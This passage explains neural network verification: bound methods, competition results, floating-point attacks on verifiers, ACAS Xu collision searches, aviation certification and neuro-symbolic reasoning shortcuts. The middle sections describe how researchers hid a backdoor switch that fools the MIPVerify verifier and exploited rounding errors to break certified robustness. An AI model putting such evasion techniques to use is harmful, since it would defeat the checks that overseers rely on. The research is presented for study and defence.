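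For the two sensors, let z be x1 − x2, which lies between −1 and 1. On that range ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, and ReLU(−z) never rises above (1 − z)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (1 − z)/2 = 1

The z cancels out, so this method proves that y is at most 1 without any split.

The lines are sometimes too loose to prove a true property. For example, h1 can never exceed x1, because subtracting x2 cannot make x1 larger. But when both readings are 0, the line (z + 1)/2 still allows h1 to be as high as 0.5. The tool then has to treat positive and non-positive z as separate cases, and in each case both lines match the ReLU exactly.

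Branch and bound combines the two techniques. The tool first calculates a bound for the whole region and stops if that bound proves the property. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, calculates a tighter bound for each part, discards any part it has proved, and splits the rest again. If a part contains a real violation, the search can find a counterexample.

The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. It won the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The α stands for the slopes of the lines, many of which the tool can choose. Any line αz with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU(z), so the tool adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β stands for a method of including the conditions that each split adds. These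 computations run on graphics processors.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Engineers can also make the proof easier by changing the network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on each example. Certified training also reduces the worst error that the calculated bounds allow anywhere in the example's neighbourhood. This favours networks that are robust and whose bounds are tight enough to prove it.

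Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers in this way. Two of them sort small pictures from a standard collection, CIFAR-10, into ten classes, and were trained to resist changes of up to 2 in pixel values that run from 0 to 255. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures:

```
                   correct label   correct and proved robust   undecided
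standard network       83.5%                66.0%                 6.6%
wider network          85.4%                60.3%                14.3%
```

Proving robustness for two-thirds of the pictures is a considerable achievement, but it comes with lower accuracy. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of these pictures correctly. For changes of up to 8 instead of 2, the standard network's accuracy fell to 57.2%, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 35.5% of the pictures.

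The wider network has a smaller share of cases proved robust, but it may not be less robust. If all the undecided cases turned out to be robust, it would reach 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network. Ladner and colleagues include Kaulen's warning that better training has limited practical value if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

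The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reported eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the regular track. In 2026 thirteen tools competed, and the regular track had 24 sets with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The organisers counted one of its answers as incorrect.

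The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so AI can now write verification tools that rival those that specialists spent years developing.

The ACAS Xu problems have become easy. The 2026 set had 186 of them, covering the original ten properties, and three tools solved them all within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, often in a few seconds. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. Some of these were problems that Reluplex could not settle in 2017. This is the clearest success of network verification, because no amount of testing could have given an exact answer to every problem.

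One group of problems combined small networks with equations for how a machine moves. The machines were simple, with two to six numbers describing their state. The tool had to prove or refute that a machine starting in a certain set of safe states would never leave it, much like the recoverable region in the Simplex architecture. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, proving six properties and refuting six.

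Results were worse for networks that recognise traffic signs. Most of these networks' layers had weights of only +1 or −1, and the best two networks labelled more than 95% of German test images correctly. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 robustness properties, and no tool proved any of the 45. A counterexample can be as useful to an engineer as a proof, because it is an input on which the network fails.

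In another set, small networks classified sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. The two best tools solved all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples to 662. A language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the network receives 30 of them. The proofs cover only what happens after this conversion. A counterexample is therefore a list of 30 numbers, which may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

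The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest was VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties tested on it. Some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's units fixed on or off, so the result does not show that α,β-CROWN could prove arbitrary properties of a network that size.

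Networks a thousand times smaller were harder to verify. One set of test problems used two vision transformers, image classifiers with the same basic design as language models, each with roughly 70,000 weights. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 robustness properties, for changes of at most 1 in 255. The organisers had already removed the easiest cases, so the tool would succeed more often on ordinary pictures. But the networks were unusually shallow and narrow, to give the tools a chance, and labelled only about 60% of pictures correctly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties. The set was not designed to expose false proofs, so its results cannot confirm that ACT's proofs were correct.

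### Parts of language models

Language models are far larger than any of these networks. GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, has 20 billion weights, about 145 times as many as VGG-16. The leading models of 2026 are probably much larger, but their developers rarely publish the sizes.

Transformers are hard to verify partly because of their size and partly because of how attention works. An attention head calculates how much each token (a word or part of a word) should draw on the others. It multiplies numbers from one token, the query, by numbers from another, the key, to get a score. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average information from all the tokens. When the query and the key can both change, their product is curved. A verifier can represent a ReLU exactly by splitting it once into two straight pieces, but no finite number of splits can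 represent a curved product exactly.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to reuse the methods for ReLUs. Suppose q and k both lie between 0 and 1. Their product is never more than q and never more than k. The leading earlier method always used the same one of these bounds, even when the other was much better. If q is 0.9 and k is 0.2, the product is 0.18, and the two bounds are 0.9 and 0.2. Taking the smaller bound each time would be best, but it is not a linear operation. It can, however, be written with a ReLU:

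min(q, k) = q − ReLU(q − k)

Existing tools that enclose a ReLU between lines can then be applied. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,400 problems with ten small models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and obtained tighter bounds for most of them. The proofs establish that small changes to the numbers representing certain words do not change the model's judgment. However, they describe the verification of transformers as "at a very early stage".

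*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) analyzed a real language model, GPT-2 small from 2019, but only one attention head at a time. When an existing tool gives a poor bound for a head, an engineer cannot tell whether the head is fragile or the tool is weak. Ataei's method addresses this with a proven limit on how far its bound can be from the true value. Halving the size of the input changes reduces that limit to about a quarter. On every head, the bounds were tighter than those of the original CROWN method and its α version, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

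Ataei also proved that finding the exact worst case for a head is NP-hard even with only two tokens, if the query can vary. If the query is fixed, a computer can find it efficiently. Either way, the result covers only how slight changes in one head's input affect what that head adds to the model's internal calculations. GPT-2 small's output depends on 144 heads and the other layers between them.

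## How verified networks could still fail, 2020 to 2026

Most verifiers treat a network as an exact formula over the real numbers. Computers usually run networks in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The verifiers mostly calculate in floating point too, because it is fast. The rounding errors are normally tiny, and before 2020 researchers rarely discussed how they might affect a proof.

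### A large number that absorbs a small one

The common double-precision format keeps about 16 significant digits. Near 10¹⁷ it can represent only every sixteenth whole number, so adding 1 changes nothing, and the order of a calculation affects its result:

```
(10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 = 1
(10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ = 0
```

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network around this effect. One of its units calculates

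c = max(0, 10¹⁷·s − 10¹⁷ + 1)

where s is a signal from an earlier unit that is 1 for some inputs and drops to 0 for others. When s is 1, the running network subtracts the large numbers first and gets c = 1. When s is 0, c is 0 as well, so the unit works as a switch.

Zombori and colleagues attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which means it can in theory settle every question about a ReLU network. MIPVerify passes the problem to a general-purpose solver, which may add the numbers in a different order. If it does, the solver finds that c is always 0 and concludes that the switch can never turn on. They tried 8,500 settings of the network with each of three solvers, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time.

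They then hid the switch in a network that reads handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is slightly brighter than black, the switch turns on and the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. They used MIPVerify to calculate the percentage of test images for which a change of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could produce a wrong label. It reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network. The true figure was 100%, because brightening that one pixel by about 0.05 was always enough.

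An inspector would notice a weight of 10¹⁷, but the attack on the simple network still nearly always worked when Zombori and colleagues spread the large constant over 20 or 50 layers with modest weights.

Zombori and colleagues also found a defence that needs little computation: changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This does not affect the accuracy of an ordinary network, but in a backdoored one the two large constants no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder is far bigger than 1. About half the time, the switch then sticks in the off position and the backdoor is harmless. Otherwise, the verifier can usually detect the backdoor. In one test of a network whose switch had not stuck in the off position, MIPVerify found the backdoor for 98.3% of the images. They expected other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

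### Attacking an ordinary network

An attacker does not have to design the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked small image classifiers that they had trained in a standard way to be robust. Their method has three steps:

1. Take a picture that MIPVerify certifies as robust, and darken it until the certificate only just holds.
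2. Search the certified region around it for the picture on which the network comes closest to changing its answer.
3. Make random changes of at most two ten-millionths to the pixel values until rounding errors tip the answer over.

They ran the networks with five different programs for convolution, a standard calculation in image classifiers, on 32 pictures from each of two collections. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a picture inside the certified region that received a different label.

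With the same weights, the attack's success depended heavily on which program ran the network. The attack succeeded on 25 of 32 CIFAR-10 pictures with a fast program that makes larger rounding errors, and on 6 of 32 with another program on the same graphics processor. For a proof this precise, the same weights in a different program are a different system, and the verifier had not proved anything about any of the five programs.

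These failures lie at the very edge of the certified regions, so a camera would rarely produce one by accident. That is somewhat reassuring if the concern is noise, but people usually want robustness certificates to protect against an attacker who deliberately searches for failures, and Jia and Rinard showed how to conduct that search.

Verifiers that use looser bounds have some protection because they tend to reject borderline cases. CROWN could prove robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images, but for none of the darkened ones. But Jia and Rinard also fooled CROWN when they could choose the network's weights.

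### Repairing the arithmetic

A verifier can allow for rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. It would calculate that 10¹⁷ + 1 lies between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁷ + 16, and that subtracting 10¹⁷ leaves a result between 0 and 16. This range is wide, but it includes the true answer, 1, so the verifier can no longer rule out that the switch turns on.

Some incomplete verifiers already accounted for rounding error in 2020. Jia and Rinard thought complete verifiers could do the same, but the bounds would have to cover rounding in the running network as well as in the verifier. Switching to a faster multiplication method or a chip that keeps fewer digits could invalidate the result. They therefore wanted sound verifiers to specify which implementations their results apply to.

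Another repair is to restrict every weight and signal in the network to multiples of a fixed step. If the steps are large compared with any possible rounding error, the program can remove the error completely by rounding each result to the nearest allowed value. The verifier's calculations then match the running network's exactly. However, researchers knew much less about training robust networks under this restriction.

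Differences between computers are harder to deal with. Two chips that add the same numbers in different orders may get 1 and 0, and an attacker can build a network that uses the difference to detect which computer it is running on. Researchers have since designed classifiers that behave well in exact arithmetic, and so pass even a sound verifier, but swap their two classes in one deployment environment. Zombori and colleagues point out that a processor adding many numbers in parallel may group them differently from one run to the next, so a complete guarantee would have to cover every grouping.

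### Checking the verifier's answer

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. A mature verifier is a large, heavily optimised program, and according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), verifying one directly is close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

A claim that no counterexample exists needs more evidence than a counterexample, which is easy to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a certificate that is a tree recording how the verifier split the problem into cases. Each final case comes with a list of numbers that proves it impossible.

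The network with two distance sensors shows what these numbers do. The engineer wanted to prove that its output y never exceeds 1.5. In the case where x1 is at least x2, the output is y = x1 − x2, and a counterexample would have to satisfy

```
y = x1 − x2
x1 ≤ 1
x2 ≥ 0
y > 1.5
```

The first three lines together give y ≤ 1, which contradicts the fourth. The certificate lists the number to multiply each line by, which here is 1. In a larger problem these numbers might be 0.37 or 12, and the verifier could take hours to find them. The checker only has to multiply, add the results and confirm the contradiction. It then does the same for the case where x1 is less than x2, and confirms that the two cases cover every input.

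Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce proof certificates. But according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker also uses floating point, so rounding errors could affect the check. Researchers later wrote a checker in Imandra, a language for both running programs and proving them correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes this as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, and adds that newer verifiers with probabilistic guarantees still lack certificates.

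Producing a certificate takes extra work. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes verifying a simplified version of the network first and starting the certificate only after that succeeds. One part of the certificate proves the property for the simplified network, and the other proves that the simplification was legitimate.

A certificate can show that the verifier's analysis of the formula was correct, but the running network's output may still differ from the formula's. An exact check would have exposed the backdoor in the digit reader, because that network calculated the exact answer, 1, when it ran. An attacker could instead build a network that is harmless in exact arithmetic and misbehaves only when a computer rounds the numbers.

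### Collisions despite good advice

Researchers found failures in ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones, that even perfect arithmetic would not have prevented. The properties that Katz and colleagues had checked in 2017 each concerned a single piece of advice, such as never advising "clear" when another aircraft is straight ahead. But whether two aircraft collide depends on a long sequence of advice and on how the drone moves in response. Engineers call the controller and the world it acts on a closed loop.

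In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the closed loop was safe with the same prototype networks. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows every instruction instantly and exactly, another aircraft that flies in a straight line, and constant speeds for both. The system gives new advice every second, and the drone turns at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one. They defined a collision as the aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation and, for simplicity, checked for this only once a second.

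They searched backwards from the collisions:

1. Take a small group of similar collisions in which the drone's last instruction was, for example, "weak left".
2. Calculate where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier positions and keep only the ones where they would really have advised "weak left".
4. Repeat from the positions that remain.

If no positions remain, no path leads to that group of collisions. If the search gets back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

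There are infinitely many possible positions, so Bak and Tran added a step that rounds the inputs before they reach the networks. They initially rounded positions to steps of 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. The networks then receive only a limited number of different inputs, and the search can simply run them all without analysing any ReLUs. This works for any kind of network, provided that it has few inputs. The number of groups of collisions to check was

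```
    4 positions
×  11 speeds of the drone
×  12 speeds of the other aircraft
× 240 headings
×   5 previous instructions
×   2 cases (same altitude, or altitudes converging)
= 1,267,200
```

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. The rounding could have caused the collision, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with the original networks and no rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

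In one encounter, a fast aircraft approaches a slow drone from behind. The drone is already moving away from the other aircraft's path, but the networks turn it back and cause the collision. In another, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before impact, just as the angle to the other aircraft passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network receives two very different numbers, which Bak and Tran suspect caused the failure.

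Such collisions are rare. Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters under the same assumptions, in batches of 1.5 million. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, an average of 17 encounters per batch ended in a collision. When their altitudes were converging, fewer than one in ten batches would be expected to contain any collisions. Drones with the system could therefore still have far fewer collisions than drones without it. But random testing missed many of the dangerous situations. In 300 million simulated encounters, no drone flying faster than 452 feet per second collided, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

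Bak and Tran obtained a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The proof applies to the system with finer rounding, so an aircraft would need that rounding step for the proof to cover it. The networks would then behave like the kind of large lookup table their developers had wanted to replace, although they would still need much less memory.

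The favourable assumptions make the collisions stronger evidence of a flaw. If a system fails even with perfect sensors and a drone that follows every command, its developers have to fix it before they consider harder conditions. The same assumptions weaken the proof, which does not cover noisy sensors, delayed turns or another aircraft that changes course.

The earlier properties were true and worth proving, but they covered only a small part of the system's task and were not what people wanted from it. Proofs about single pieces of advice, however many, could not establish safety without a description of how the aircraft move.

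### Fog, rotation and wrong labels

People can write down what they want from a collision avoidance system, but for an image classifier the usual substitute for such a specification is local robustness to small pixel changes. Jia and Rinard define it by comparing the network's answer for a changed picture with its answer for the original, whether or not that answer was right. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and does the same for every slightly altered copy of the picture, is robust by this definition. Zombori and colleagues compare with the true label instead, which is better but works only for pictures that somebody has already labelled, not for the new ones a car's camera takes all the time.

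Small pixel changes also exclude most of what happens to real pictures. Light fog moves every pixel towards a pale grey. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the grey is 200, a simple formula for fog of strength t is

new pixel = (1 − t) × old pixel + t × 200

At t = 0.3, a dark pixel with a value of 50 becomes 95, a change far outside the limits of 2 or 8 that verifiers commonly test. Turning a picture by a few degrees can change a pixel at the edge of a sign from black to white. Raising the limit to include such changes would not help, because the region would then include pictures of almost anything.

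A semantic specification describes the change itself instead of limiting each pixel separately. For fog, the engineer adds a fog formula to the front of the network and lets t, the fog's strength, vary from 0 to 0.3. The region then contains only one picture at different strengths of fog. It can be easier to verify than the usual region because one number varies instead of thousands. Rotation takes more work because pixel values do not change linearly with the angle. The verification tool has to divide the angles into short ranges and bound the pixel values in each. Researchers have also applied such methods to brightness and contrast, among other changes.

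This brings P closer to what people want, but it assumes that the formula resembles real fog. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, while the formula applies the same amount of fog to the whole picture. A proof for every t up to 0.3 therefore does not cover a photograph in which the road ahead has vanished and the bonnet is clear. Engineers would need a better formula for that case, and they would still have to show that it resembles real fog.

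### Proof as one item of evidence

Semantic requirements are easier to write when the inputs have a clear meaning. In the ForMuLA project, which reported in 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. An engineer might require, for example, that more wear never increases the estimate. The project found that formal methods could help to assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for certification, but that the tools still needed improvement to handle larger networks. According to EASA, a later research project used ACAS Xu as one of its test cases.

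Regulators need a new form of evidence for neural networks because the usual ones do not suit them. In conventional avionics, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights, and that a single test can exercise every unit in a network. They write that formal methods are "being explored", along with runtime monitors and automatically generated tests, as an acceptable way to meet EASA's objectives.

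Several of these objectives cover problems that a proof about the trained network does not. Developers have to document every conversion between the training software and the version on the aircraft, and show that it does not make the network behave worse. If the hardware changes, they have to work out which evidence is still valid. These requirements would not prevent every rounding attack, but they make someone responsible for checking that the aircraft runs the same system the proof covers.

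In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) listed the evidence it expects for AI systems, including requirements, verification and validation, robustness testing, control over the training data, and monitoring in service, all connected to the aircraft's safety assessment. The list does not single out formal proof. EASA had proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and in June 2026 it released further draft guidance, which it says extends to symbolic AI and reinforcement learning.

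The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation since 2019, and their working group has presented on its use of formal methods. Aviation ranks software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limits the first edition to level C and below, and to networks that do not continue learning in use. The level depends on how serious a failure would be, so a network with an excellent robustness proof could still fall outside the standard. The first ballot on the draft attracted about 1,800 comments. The group had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target publication date of December 31, 2026. Worked examples of its application are due in June 2027.

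The US Federal Aviation Administration has preferred to learn from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins submitted the network's design, its intended operating conditions, an account of its training data, and test results. Collins and the agency agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. They chose a level D function for the trial because the network only advises the pilot, who decides what altitude to fly.

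## Neuro-symbolic programs and the meaning of their symbols, 2018 to 2026

In a neuro-symbolic program, a neural network turns the raw input into symbols, such as "pedestrian" or "red light", and explicit logic computes the answer from them. Requirements that nobody could write in terms of pixels are much easier to write using these symbols. People write the rules, as they did for expert systems, and the network only has to learn to recognise what is in the input.

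The training data usually doesn't include the correct symbols. For a driving program, it might consist of camera images, each labeled with the action that a good driver took, because recording actions takes less work than marking every pedestrian and traffic light by hand. The network therefore has to learn its symbols from the final answers (here, the driver's actions).

### Adding handwritten digits

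Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, presented a programming language for this design. It extends ProbLog, a logic language in which facts can have probabilities. Their best-known example adds two handwritten digits, and its main rule is

```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.
```

Images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z is the sum of X2 and Y2. A neural network estimates which digit each image shows by giving each of the ten possible digits a probability. Each training example is a pair of images labeled only with the sum of their digits.

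Suppose that the only digits are 0 and 1. For one pair of images, the network gives a probability of 0.9 that the first digit is 1 and 0.8 that the second digit is 1. The program multiplies the probabilities for each combination of digits, then adds up the combinations that have the same sum:

```
sum 0:  0 and 0                0.1 × 0.2               = 0.02
sum 1:  1 and 0, or 0 and 1    0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8   = 0.26
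sum 2:  1 and 1                0.9 × 0.8               = 0.72
```

The program's answer is 2. If the correct sum is 1, training has to raise the 0.26. With p and q for the network's two probabilities, the formula is

P(sum = 1) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The probability of the correct sum has slope 1 − 2q = −0.6 with respect to p and 1 − 2p = −0.8 with respect to q. Both slopes are negative, so lowering either p or q helps, and lowering q helps more. Reducing q from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the probability of the correct sum to 0.34, while reducing p from 0.9 to 0.8 raises it only to 0.32. This makes sense because one of the digits must be 0 and the network was less certain about the second.

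DeepProbLog calculates these slopes automatically and passes them back to the network. Ordinary training then adjusts the network's weights to move its probabilities in the right direction. This works without giving the logic access to the weights or the network access to the rules.

In Manhaeve and colleagues' tests, the digit program learned faster and became more accurate than ordinary networks that also had to learn addition. After training on single digits, it could add three-digit numbers with only a small change to the program. They also wrote a sorting program in which the network learned only when to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of four numbers, the program sorted lists of 64 with 100% accuracy, compared with 21% for an earlier system that also combined a network with a program.

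### Encouraging a rule or enforcing it

DeepProbLog still applies its rules after training. Semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses them only during training. Suppose that a driving network can choose the actions "stop" and "move forward", and that the rule forbids choosing both. For one image, the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.7 and "move forward" 0.2. If the two are independent, the possible combinations are

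```
                      network alone    rule enforced
stop only                 0.56             0.65
move forward only         0.06             0.07
neither                   0.24             0.28
both                      0.14             0
```

The semantic loss is −log of the total probability of the permitted combinations. Here that total is 0.86, so the loss is about 0.15. The loss would be 0 if the network gave "both" zero probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. As with any penalty of this kind, the trained network can still choose both actions for a new image.

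An output layer can enforce the rule instead. It sets the probability of the forbidden combination to 0, so no image can make the system choose both actions. It then divides the other probabilities by 0.86 so that they add up to 1 again. The right-hand column shows the result.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), compares how much computation the methods need. Semantic loss needs less once the network is trained, because engineers can then discard the rules. Logic Tensor Networks, another popular method, replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. This can be faster than adding up probabilities, but it may treat equivalent rules differently. For example, if the truth of "A and B" is the product of the two degrees, and A is 0.5 true, then "A and A" is 0.25 true, even though it means the same as A.

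Advocates based the safety claim on enforcement, since a system that cannot break a traffic rule seems a good choice for a car. They also expected these programs to need less data, because the network would not have to learn what people had already written down, and to be easier to understand, because users could trace every answer back to named symbols. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) described a common belief that a network's symbols are easier to understand because they comply with the rules. Manhaeve and colleagues wrote that other programs could reuse their digit network for "arbitrary tasks involving digits". Reuse and easier understanding both depend on the symbols meaning what their names suggest.

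### Right answers from wrong symbols

Suppose that the program calculates the exclusive or (XOR) of two binary digits instead of their sum. XOR is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Now suppose that the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

```
true digits    correct XOR    network's digits    program's XOR
  0 and 0           0              1 and 1               0
  0 and 1           1              1 and 0               1
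  1 and 0           1              0 and 1               1
  1 and 1           0              0 and 0               0
```

The program gives the right answer for every input even though the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The logic is correct, and more data would not help because the table already covers all the possible inputs. With addition, the same swap would soon produce a wrong answer, since the network would read two 1s as two 0s and the program would give 0 instead of 2.

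Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave a formal definition of this kind of failure, the reasoning shortcut. It is a way of assigning symbols that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true symbols. In the simplest case, the network always assigns the same symbols to inputs that have the same true symbols. Let g be the true symbols, α(g) the network's symbols, and β the function that computes an answer from symbols. Then α is a shortcut if

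β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for some g.

Researchers can therefore count a task's shortcuts before training a network. In the XOR task, each answer comes from two combinations of digits. If the network processes both images together, it can map each combination to either of the two that give the same answer. That allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 assignments, one correct and 15 shortcuts. If the network processes each image separately and in the same way, the only shortcut left is swapping 0 and 1.

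Some shortcuts let a network satisfy the rules without doing the task. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes these trivial solutions from those in which the network settles on a different interpretation, as in the XOR swap. Marra and colleagues give a trivial example in which a network receives three images of digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by labelling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

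### Pedestrians as red lights

Marconato and colleagues' main example in 2023 was a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data contain only images and the correct action. A network can fit them perfectly while representing pedestrians as red lights:

```
in the road          network's symbols    car     ambulance in an emergency
red light only       red light            stop    go
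pedestrian only      red light            stop    go
both                 red light            stop    go
neither              none                 go      go
```

A car whose network mistakes pedestrians for red lights still does the right thing, because its rules tell it to stop for both. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians, the ambulance will drive at a pedestrian in an emergency even though its rules are correct.

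The shortcut also undermines the other benefits. If somebody asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian, the program's explanation is that there was a red light. A verification tool could prove that the car stops whenever the symbol "pedestrian" is true, but this network never makes that symbol true, so the proof would not guarantee that the car stops for real pedestrians. Towell and Shavlik had warned that symbols in KBANN could change meaning in a similar way.

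There are many of these shortcuts because many situations call for the same action. If M combinations of symbols lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of assignments that fit by M to the power M. In the table, three combinations lead to "stop" and one to "go", so 27 assignments fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts. If we add a symbol for a green light and let the car go only on green with no pedestrian or red light, seven combinations lead to "stop" and the number of shortcuts rises to 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542. These counts assume that every combination occurs and that the network can learn any assignment.

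A program with shortcuts can still be useful. As Marconato and colleagues point out in their survey, shortcuts do not reduce its accuracy on data like the training data, and an output layer still enforces the rules. Someone who only needs the XOR of two digits can safely ignore the swap.

### How often networks take shortcuts

A task can have many possible shortcuts without networks learning them, so Marconato and colleagues measured how often it happened. In 2023 they trained programs with DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on two small tasks, with every combination of symbols in the training data. For each method and task they collected 30 programs that fitted the answers almost perfectly, and checked how many had learned a shortcut:

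```
                        DeepProbLog   semantic loss   Logic Tensor Networks
XOR of three bits           100%          100%               100%
sum of two digits            97%           83%               100%
```

These networks processed all the bits or digits together, so they could, for example, exchange the first digit and the second. When the researchers made the networks process each bit or digit separately, the rate fell to 0% in all six cases. This worked for XOR partly because there were three bits. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout changes the XOR of three bits but not of two, so a network that made this swap would give wrong answers.

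Separate processing was not enough when the training data left out some combinations. In another test, the researchers trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. They used the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100. With semantic loss, the program scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. The other two methods scored 85.1 and 98.1 on the sums, and at most 0.3 on the digits. Random guessing would get about one digit in ten right. The networks did worse because they had learned a consistent code in which nearly every digit stood for another.

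The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving images. The network had to recognise 21 yes-or-no symbols, from which the rules derived four possible actions. The rules guaranteed that the program would never output "stop" and "move forward" together. The program scored 71.4 on the actions but 39.4 on the symbols.

Shortcuts caused only part of that shortfall, because real street scenes are hard to recognise and some of the labels were poor. When the researchers added labels for the symbols during training, the symbol score rose to 60.5, so missing labels explain about 21 points of the shortfall. The score for actions fell to 68.2, so a developer who looked only at the actions would have chosen the program with the worse symbols.

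### When right answers guarantee right symbols

Whether shortcuts exist depends on the rules, the training data, the training objective and the design of the network. Rules that allow only one combination of symbols for each answer prevent shortcuts. For two yes-or-no symbols A and B, the rule Y = 2A + B meets this condition because the answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 each come from a different combination. The rule "A or B" doesn't meet it because three different combinations make it true. Driving rules can rarely meet it because there are far more situations than actions.

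Better training data can make up for weaker rules. Suppose that the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, are enough to prevent this:

1. The only digit that gives 10 when added to itself is 5, so the network must read 5 correctly.
2. Since 4 + 5 = 9, it must then read 4 correctly.
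3. Since 5 + 3 = 8, it must read 3 correctly.
4. Since 3 + 2 = 5, it must read 2 correctly.

This argument requires the network to process each digit separately and in the same way, wherever it appears.

The survey explains a general version, which Bortolotti and colleagues proved in 2025. If a task has no shortcuts of the kind defined above, any program that fits the answers perfectly must have the right symbols. The proof assumes correct rules and unlimited data. It also assumes that each image determines its symbols and that each combination of symbols determines one answer. Finally, the logic must give a less certain answer when the network splits probability between symbols that lead to different answers. DeepProbLog and semantic loss satisfy this condition, but some kinds of fuzzy logic may not.

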